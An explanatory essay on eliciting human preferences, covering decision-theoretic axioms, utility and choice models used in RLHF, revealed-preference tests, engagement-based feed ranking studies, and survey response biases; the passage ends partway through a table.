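# Eliciting human preferences: the methods, their limits and the missing ground truth

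## What a preference is and what elicitation must assume

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want. Marketing researchers do it with sales records and focus groups. Companies that build AI chatbots do it by showing someone two answers to the same prompt and recording which one the person picks. Both groups want a model of the person that also ranks options the person has not yet faced. Most of the vocabulary comes from decision theory, the formal study of the reasoning behind choices.

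### Preference relations

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and always compares two items. To state a preference in this sense, we have to say that Anna prefers tea to coffee, not just that she likes tea. Philosophers and economists dispute whether this ranking is a matter of choice, feeling or judgment, but they mostly use the same formal framework.

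That apparatus starts from one relation, weak preference. Write A ≽ B when a person finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A. If both hold, the person is indifferent. Decision theorists usually add two axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The completeness axiom rules out the answer "I can't compare them", which is different from indifference. The axiom seems plausible for a choice between two investment portfolios, but much less so for an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* (2015), where the choice is between two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Some people who can't compare two options would arrive at one particular preference if they learned more or thought harder.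 Others could arrive at any of several preferences, or never arrive at one. A forced-choice question produces an answer in all of these cases, and the answer doesn't show which case it came from.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays for C, then for B, then for A again, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. One argument against transitivity uses a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent at every step, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Such cases may show only that people are not perfectly rational, but they are still a problem for elicitation, which relies on those people's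 answers.

### Utility functions, ordinal and cardinal

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive, because the options can then be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed, and numbered by rank.

Economists call these numbers ordinal because they convey only the order of the options. Any renumbering that keeps the order represents the preferences equally well, so averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. Suppose one coin flip gives a prize numbered 2 or 4, and another gives a prize numbered 0 or 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the best prize from 5 to 10 keeps the order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's 3.

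Before the twentieth century, economists largely took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and explained a person's preference for one option by the greater pleasure it yields. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank their options. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, reintroduced magnitudes of utility by deriving them from preferences among gambles.

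Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam last. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and we adjust p until she is indifferent. If we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and that of Cardiff to 1, and she is indifferent at p = 3/4, then the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, and so is Bangkok. Had she been indifferent at p = 1/10, Bangkok's utility would have been 1/10, only slightly above Amsterdam's. These utilities are cardinal, which means that the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful.

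The calculation assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this assumption holds exactly when her preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and satisfy two more axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two lotteries never reverses their order.

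Independence is the axiom people are best known for breaking. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953, many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34% chance of 2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars removed from both options, so under independence anyone who prefers the certain 2,400 dollars should also prefer the 34% chance of it. If the outcomes consist only of money, no utility function makes both of these people's choices maximise expected utility.

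Even where the axioms hold, utilities have no natural zero or unit. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff puts Bangkok at 4 and describes the same person equally well. Utilities therefore can't be compared across people. Two travellers may give identical answers to every question about holidays and lotteries even though one would love Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

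This theory matters to AI because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to score well on a model of what people prefer. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that RLHF relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify giving each output a single score, but that its conditions essentially fail there because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and can be circular.

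### The response model

Nobody observes a preference relation. Researchers observe a purchase, a click, a mark on a scale or a sentence. Between the two they have to put a response model, an assumed rule that links a person's preferences to what the person does when asked or watched:

hidden preference → response model → observation

Elicitation runs this scheme backwards, from an observation to a utility function, and Bayes' rule shows why it still needs the response model. The probability of a utility function U given an observation is proportional to the probability of the observation given U, times the prior probability of U. The first of these factors is the response model. Suppose a guest takes tea when the host offers tea or coffee. This is evidence that the guest likes tea only if guests tend to take what they like. If this guest always takes whatever the host seems to be having,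 the choice is instead evidence of what the host seemed to be having.

The simplest response model, in which people always choose the option with the higher utility, can't explain why they contradict themselves. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same risky choice again repeat their answer only about 75–85% of the time. Either their utilities shift with circumstances, or the utilities stay fixed and the response contains error from inattention, mood or misreading. Like most of the literature, Chen and Liu attribute the inconsistency to error. They add a random disturbance to each option's utility and assume that the person picks the option with the higher total. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), such models came to AI from psychology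 and economics, where they have a long history.

The approach extends well beyond explicit choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one response model can cover comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and a person switching a robot off. For each kind of behaviour, the model needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a mapping from those options to things the robot could do. When someone hits the off switch, their other option was to leave the robot alone. Pressing the switch maps to "move as far as this and then stop" and leaving the robot alone maps to "carry on as planned", so the robot can infer that the person ranks stopping higher. The weak point is the option set. For a demonstration, the standard assumption is that the person could have demonstrated any path at all. Jeon and colleagues concede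 that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a wrong inference about what the person wants.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

The rule that Jeon and colleagues use, and that most of machine learning uses with them, is the Boltzmann choice rule:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(c))$$

Here c is one of the available options, P(c) is the probability that the person chooses it, and U(c) is its utility (its expected utility, if the outcome is uncertain). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing exp(β U(c)) by the sum of exp(β U) over all the options gives probabilities that add up to one. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest utility.

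With two options only the gap in utility matters:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[U(A) - U(B)])}$$

With β set to 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual starting point for RLHF.

The rule follows exactly if the random disturbances in Chen and Liu's scheme are independent and have a particular bell-like shape, the Gumbel distribution. Jeon and colleagues derive it another way, as the least committal assumption about someone who on average gets within a fixed distance of the best option. But one of its odd consequences is that the relative odds of choosing two options never depend on what else is available. Betancourt (2026) works through the standard counterexample in *Discrete Choice Modeling*. Commuters split evenly between driving and a blue bus, and the company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The rule then gives each of the three options a third of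 the commuters, which means a third of the drivers would switch to the bus just because it now comes in a second color.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic problem, which is that the rule allows for random errors, while people often depart from the best choice systematically, as when the wording of a question shifts everyone's answer in the same direction. The rule also gives no warning when preferences have no utility function behind them. Fitting it to one choice from each of the stamp collector's three pairs gives the three stamps equal scores, the same result as for someone who doesn't care which stamp she has.

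Choice data also can't separate β from the utility gap, because they determine only the product of the two. Suppose a person picks A over B 73% of the time. A utility gap of 1 with β = 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and so does a gap of one third with β = 3. The person may strongly prefer A and answer carelessly, or slightly prefer it and answer carefully. Asking the question ten thousand more times would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

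*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a model in which every AI response has its own average reward and its own amount of noise. Multiplying all the averages and all the noise levels (as standard deviations) by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so something outside the comparisons must set the scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the modeller sets it by fixing the noise. Chen and Liu instead fix the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, after which they can estimate the noise. Fang and colleagues add labels that record whether a single response meets a low threshold and a high threshold. In their experiments, those labels come from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scale depends on another model's output.

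Little is lost when one person answers and β is constant, because the gaps in value between options can still be compared. If she picks A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, the second gap is twice the first, whatever the unit. This comparison fails if β varies, say because C and D are easier to tell apart or because a different person answered. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) nonetheless describes the standard practice as using one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

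Overestimating β is a worse mistake than underestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating it is particularly harmful when a robot infers what a person wants. This may be because a high β gives too much weight to accidental choices. Suppose the two hypotheses are that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1, and the person chooses B once. With β = 1, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 2.7. With β = 3, they shift by a factor of 20, even if the person chose B by accident.

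Theorists often assume all this away. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) assumes "as usual" that the learner knows the response model, but acknowledges that this assumption could realistically fail if people offered an "undecided" button press it to avoid the effort of deciding.

### Stated and revealed preference

Elicitation methods differ in the kind of observation they start from. Researchers infer revealed preferences from what a person chooses, such as a purchase, and stated preferences from what a person says, rates or writes. Betancourt draws the line between actual and hypothetical choices, and warns that the two can reflect different utilities, so a focus group and the sales figures may disagree even if everyone answered honestly. The distinction is less clear in AI. A paid annotator who clicks on the better of two chatbot answers makes an actual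 choice, but she is only judging the answers and does not have to rely on the one she picks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such comparisons as stated preferences.

Asking people questions can reveal preferences that observing their choices cannot. For example, people have preferences about which prize a lottery will pay out, though nobody gets to choose that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret an answer. It can be one more piece of behaviour, like a purchase, or a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. Under either interpretation, the researcher needs a response model, because people also misreport, guess and try to please.

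### Ground truth

When a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, a rain gauge later shows whether it rained. After a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check whether rain fell on about 70% of those days. The gauge's readings don't depend on the forecaster's model, so they provide ground truth, an independent record of the right answer.

No later observation reveals a person's preferences directly. A researcher can test a prediction of someone's next choice by watching that choice, but the choice is another observation that depends on the response model. It cannot separate a utility gap of 1 with β = 1 from a gap of one third with β = 3, because both predict the same 73%. Asking the person directly yields only another response. Chen and Liu do check their estimates against a true utility function, but they wrote that function themselves for a simulated decision-maker. The difficulty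 is inherent in RLHF. Lambert notes that developers turn to preferences where there is no right answer to check, as there would be for a sum or a piece of code with tests, and that the reward model they train is a noisy proxy.

Any elicitation method therefore raises two questions. The first is how stable its answers are and how well they predict what people later do and say. The second is what else it could mean for the method to work, given that nobody has a separate record of what the person wanted.

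## Reading preferences from observed choices

Economists can study preferences without asking anyone a question. They record what a person bought and the prices she faced, and work out what else she could have bought with the same money. Paul Samuelson began this programme in 1938. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he wanted to eliminate utility and preference from economics, because nobody could observe them, and to derive the theory of consumer demand from choices alone. But later work in the programme linked choices back to utility. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that suitable restrictions on choices have the same implications for demand as the ordinal utility theory Samuelson wanted to replace. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

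### The consistency test

If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, we can infer that she finds the first at least as good. If the other bundle was cheaper, we can infer that she finds the first strictly better, since otherwise she could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on more of something she likes.

Suppose a shopper buys three apples and one pear in a week when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. The next week apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and she buys one apple and three pears.

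| Prices (apple, pear) | Cost of (3, 1) | Cost of (1, 3) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | 5 | (3, 1) |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 7 | (1, 3) |

Both times she spends 7 on one bundle when the other would have cost 5, so her first purchase reveals a preference for (3, 1) over (1, 3) and her second reveals the reverse. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases.

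Three or more purchases can contradict one another even when no two of them do. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such contradictions. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it as the requirement that there be no sequence of purchases in which each bundle is revealed at least as good as the next and the last is revealed strictly better than the first. A computer can check this quickly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which connects the test to inferring reward functions from an agent's actions, gives a method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of purchases.

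Afriat's theorem, which Hal Varian developed further in 1982, says that passing this test is enough. If the purchases satisfy GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains every one of them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) The theorem also shows how to build one. Write x_t for the bundle bought at time t, p_t for the prices and p_t · x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. GARP holds exactly when we can find a number u_t and a positive number λ_t for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

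$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

Here u_t serves as the utility of the bundle bought at time t, and λ_t as the utility of one more unit of money at that time. The utility function is then

$$U(x) = \min_t \,[\,u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)\,]$$

For the shopper above, the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ must be positive.

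If we swap her purchases, she buys (1, 3) when pears are cheap and (3, 1) when apples are cheap. Each purchase costs 5, and the other bundle would have cost 7, which is more than she spent, so she passes. But we can't tell from the theorem which bundle she prefers. With both λs at 1, the inequalities hold whether we give both bundles a utility of 0 or give either one a utility of 1 and the other 0. Her purchases therefore wouldn't help us predict which bundle she'd take if someone offered her a free choice between the two.

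Even where the record fixes the order, the utilities are only ordinal. The test also relies on the assumption that she always prefers some other bundle close to the one she has. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function would explain every possible dataset, because someone indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. And if prices stay the same and only her income changes, she passes the test however she spends it, as long as she spends all of it.

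Real purchase records often contain small violations, so economists also measure how far a person is from passing, usually with the critical cost efficiency index. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which applies the index to a language model's choices, describes it as the amount by which a budget must be relaxed to remove every violation. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The inconsistent shopper scores 5/7, or about 0.71, because if we count each 7 she spent as only 5, the bundle she turned down is no longer strictly cheaper.

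*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using such tests to evaluate AI models without labels, or known right answers. This is possible because the tests only compare choices with one another. For the same reason, a person who makes the same mistake every week can get a perfect score.

### Beliefs, menus, attention and stable taste

The shopper who bought the more expensive fruit both times may be confused, or she may believe, for example, that a high price means ripe fruit. In that case she chose ripe apples one week and ripe pears the next, and she never chose between the two bundles as the economist describes them.

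Beck illustrates mistaken belief with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict her later food choices badly. To infer what she wants from her choice, we also need an assumption about what she believed she was eating, and we can't get that assumption from the choice alone.

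The economist also has to know the menu, which consumer theory takes to be everything the shopper could afford. But if the shop had only two pears left in the first week, she could not have bought (1, 3), and the contradiction disappears. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may misjudge a person's options, and an economist can make the same mistake.

Another condition is that the person noticed the options they didn't choose. This matters most on a screen, where people see the top of a list first. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the effect of a post's position from that of its content. Its 585 participants browsed screenshots of a Reddit feed in which the researchers had rotated the same posts through different ranks and shown or hidden the counts of votes and comments. Any difference in engagement with the same post at two ranks comes from its position,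 and anyone who fits a preference model without accounting for position would mistake that difference for taste.

Finally, the shopper may like apples less than before. The test assumes that purchases from different weeks reflect one unchanging ranking. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) identifies this assumption as the main objection that Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, had to revealed preference theory. Rothbard spoke instead of "demonstrated preference", by which he meant that a choice demonstrates what someone preferred at that moment and implies nothing about any other moment. On his view, the shopper's two purchases can't contradict each other, but they also can't help anyone predict a third.

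A researcher can make any inconsistent choices look consistent by describing the options in more detail. Thoma's example is a woman who drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next, because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices look inconsistent until we describe the options as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". That description seems reasonable, but if we included the date in every description, nobody would ever face the same options twice, so nobody could fail a test of consistency.

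### Sen's objection and the defence of revealed preference

Suppose we know a person's beliefs and options, she was paying attention, and her taste hasn't changed. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that her choices can still differ from her preferences. He distinguishes two ways of being moved by other people's suffering, sympathy and commitment. His example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is torture. If knowing that it happens makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would also make you better off. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment.

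When a person chooses out of commitment, her choice is no longer evidence of what is good for her. For example, someone might pay extra for fair-trade coffee that she enjoys less than the ordinary kind. Her receipts show a consistent preference for fair-trade coffee, which is all a shop needs to know to decide what to stock. But it would be a mistake to conclude that she likes the taste, or that her life would be worse without it. Sen objects that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, view of what should be done and actual behaviour. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asks in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

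Hédoin's *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’* describes economists, the "neo-Samuelsonians", who think Sen's arguments don't undermine the modern version of revealed preference theory. In this version, as Beck explains it, "preference" is a technical term for a pattern of choices. An economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine is describing her own mind, but she can use the word differently at work. Someone who chooses fair-trade coffee therefore prefers it by definition, whatever her motives. This definition answers Sen as long as the economist only predicts purchases, but not if she also treats satisfying those preferences as a benefit to the buyer.

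The problem of belief is harder to solve by definition. In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes that economists need some facts about a person's mind, but only to describe her options, a position she calls limited mentalism. In Beck's account of her proposal, economists should describe the options as the person believes them to be and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice. Sam's option is then "a spoonful of what she takes to be avocado cream", and the description of the tea mentions the meeting. The economist doesn't have to say why Sam or the tea drinker chose as they did.

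Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces motives. A meeting changes the woman's choice because she cares about staying calm, while the colour of her cup has no effect because she doesn't care about it. To know which features to include, the economist must already know what the woman cares about.

Beck's second reason for wanting more than a pattern is that an accurate description of past choices can fail in a new situation. Suppose we observe the woman only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything she has done, but it wrongly predicts coffee on the morning of the meeting. Thoma's rule requires us to mention the meeting, but it refers to choices the woman would make, which the data don't include.

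Another objection is that if preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection depends on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. This dispute matters less for elicitation than the woman's meeting does, because a preference model is meant to rank options that the person hasn't yet faced.

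### Clicks and viewing time as evidence

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a much larger scale than economists do. Users of a large platform post far more than any one person can read, so the company must choose which posts to show each person. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a goal like "keep this person entertained" gives the company no way to decide between two particular posts. It therefore needs a measurable substitute, usually engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time).

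In outline, the company trains models to predict what a user will do with each post and adds up the predictions:

$$\text{score}(u, i) = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(u, i)$$

Here f_k(u, i) is typically the predicted probability that user u will take action k on item i, such as liking it, and w_k is the weight on that action. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm used ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. They describe such a system as optimising for revealed preferences, because it uses engagement with a post as evidence that the user wants to see it.

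A click on a post is weaker evidence of preference than a purchase. A shopper gives up pears to buy apples, while a person who clicks on a post gives up a few seconds and may not have considered how else to spend them. The company also chooses which posts to show and how to rank them. If it ranks a post so low that the user never scrolls to it, the missing click isn't evidence about her taste.

### Two selves with one record

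Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that she likes crisps and refills the bowl. She finishes that too, and goes home wishing she had eaten less. The host meant well and observed her behaviour correctly, but drew the wrong conclusion.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. While it remains interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Time spent on an item could have gone to something else worth W. The impulsive self considers only the current item. With probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, the item appeals to the impulsive self and the user automatically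 moves on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self wants to.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the reflective self gains v − W per item. Then it has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and brings the reflective self nothing. Adding the phases gives

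$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net benefit would be negative, the user never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

Some numbers show the difficulty. Let v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Average items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
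| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 9 |

Both changes raise the average session from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the benefit to the user and the other removes most of it, but a company that sees only session length can't tell which change helped. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants only to benefit its users, so better motives wouldn't solve the problem.

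If the company keeps making the content harder to put down, the session reaches ten items at p = 5/6, where the user's net benefit is zero. Engagement rises steadily up to that point, then drops to zero because the user quits altogether. The content that maximises engagement therefore leaves the user with no net benefit.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 4/5. The net benefit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where the average session is nearly fourteen items. Past p = 0.5, therefore, more engagement goes with less benefit. In general, the user loses when the extra items come after she has had enough and the content hasn't improved enough to make up for them.

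All of this assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt that perspective openly, but no usage data could justify it. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos was well spent might side with the impulsive self.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and stated wishes differ in practice on Twitter. They had 806 users in the United States install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers separately gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The chronological list served as the baseline because it reflects whom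 the user chose to follow, without the algorithm's ranking.

The users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

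The content of the tweets may explain this. Compared with the baseline, the tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the algorithm's selection, users also felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preference could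 leave people seeing more of what they already agree with.

The researchers also found a possible remedy. Many tweets had the same score, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead, hostility fell sharply without the increase in one-sided content. This works because the survey answers don't determine how to order tied tweets, so the researchers could add a second criterion that users hadn't chosen.

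The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user, and the engagement-based algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. Their answers aren't ground truth either. Some people may say they don't want angry political tweets because that seems like the proper answer.

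### Field studies from 2026

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether different kinds of behaviour carry different information. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024 and asked each user how important basic values, such as tradition or caring, were to them. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts. For each user, the researchers then computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

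People's stated values matched the posts from accounts they followed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a slightly negative correlation with people's stated values, at −0.15. This correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

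The users' behaviour may explain this. Their likes and reposts correlated with their stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the type of engagement, but their replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to posts because they disagree with them, yet X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to a source that Epstein and colleagues cite. An algorithm that treats angry replies as a sign of interest will show people more posts that anger them. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, because it rests on 961 acts of engagement by 149 people and the researchers did not test cause and effect. Still, using behaviour as evidence may be less of a problem than using one response model for behaviours as different as reposting and arguing.

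The drawback that Milli and colleagues found may not generalise either. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults arranged themselves with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The self-arranged feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered ones did, which suggests that the participants were avoiding what the engagement ranking favoured. But they contained a similar amount of material from the opposing political side, and the participants said they wanted to see diverse views. People may think more about balance when they arrange a whole feed than when they judge one tweet at a time, though the two studies also differed in their participants and posts.

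Companies can combine engagement data with what users say they want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms already predict users' answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and that including these predictions in the ranking can make users more likely to stay. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) adds a user's written request to the ranking score as another weighted term. In its study, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd reported more control and satisfaction without engaging less. But most people rarely answer surveys or use such controls, while every session produces new engagement data, so engagement still dominates the ranking.

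## Asking for ratings and self-reports

A tenant's rent payments don't show whether she likes her flat, because she may not be able to afford another one. A survey can ask her directly how satisfied she is with her housing, on a scale from 0 to 10. Such questions are cheap to ask, and *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) reports that only about 2% of people skipped them in large national surveys.

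A rating also shows how strongly someone likes or dislikes an option. A tenant who picks one flat over another may love both or dislike both, and ratings of 9 and 8, or of 2 and 1, would show which. Surveys can also cover things nobody has chosen yet, such as a tram line the city hasn't built, although people don't always do what they say they would.

A preference compares two options, so a single rating is not a preference. If the tenant gives her own flat an 8 and a friend's flat a 6, we can infer that she prefers her own, provided she used the scale the same way both times. Researchers and companies usually want to average ratings and compare them across people, which requires a response model with stronger assumptions.

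### How people arrive at an answer

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment and fitting that judgment to the available answers. People can skip steps or go back, but the division helps locate errors.

A tenant asked to rate her housing first has to decide what "housing" covers. If she includes the rent and her neighbour thinks only of the rooms, they are answering different questions, and no one can tell this from their ratings alone.

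She then has to remember what living there has been like. People don't go back over a whole year, so she relies on whatever comes to mind, and a boiler that broke last week comes to mind more easily than the eleven months when it worked.

She also needs a standard to judge by. The same flat may seem good compared with her last one and poor compared with her sister's. Kaiser and Oswald mention researchers who think satisfaction ratings mainly reflect such comparisons with other people and with the past. Some people have no opinion until they are asked, and make one up on the spot.

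Finally, she has to turn "fairly content" into a number or a tick in a box. One of several well-known biases at this step is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with any statement. Suppose 10% of tenants do this, and of the others, 60% find their homes comfortable and 40% find them uncomfortable. Then 64% of all tenants will agree that their home is comfortable, and 46% will agree that it is uncomfortable. The total is 110% because the tenants who agree with everything are counted twice. Survey designers therefore mix statements with their opposites. This stops agreement bias from pushing the average in one direction, but it doesn't reveal what the people who agree with everything think.

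Social desirability bias also distorts self-reports, because people adjust their answers to look good. More people tell interviewers they voted than official records show. Researchers can measure that exaggeration against the records, but there are no such records of how satisfied tenants are. For satisfaction, researchers can only change the conditions, for instance by replacing the interviewer with a private form, and see whether the answers change. Even if the answers change, they still have to assume that the less flattering ones are honest.

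People also use the same scale differently. A simple response model says that a person chooses answer k when her satisfaction h falls between two thresholds:

$$c_{k-1} < h \le c_k$$

If one tenant has higher thresholds than another, she gives lower ratings for the same level of satisfaction. The 2023 World Happiness Report put Finland first, with an average life satisfaction of about 7.8 out of 10. To conclude that Finns are the happiest people, we have to assume that they use the same thresholds as everyone else.

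A common remedy is to subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings. This removes the difference between generous and strict raters, but it also removes any real difference between people who are satisfied with most things and people who aren't. More ratings of the same kind won't separate the two differences, just as more choices can't separate β from the utility gap.

### The assumption of equal steps

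Even if everyone shares the same thresholds, averaging their ratings still requires the step from 1 to 2 to represent the same amount of satisfaction as the step from 2 to 3.

Take a three-point scale on which everyone in group X answers 2, while half of group Y answers 1 and half answers 3. Both groups average 2. Now suppose the numbers 1 and 2 describe people's satisfaction correctly, but "3" stands for some other amount:

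| Satisfaction behind a "3" | Average of X | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 1.55 |

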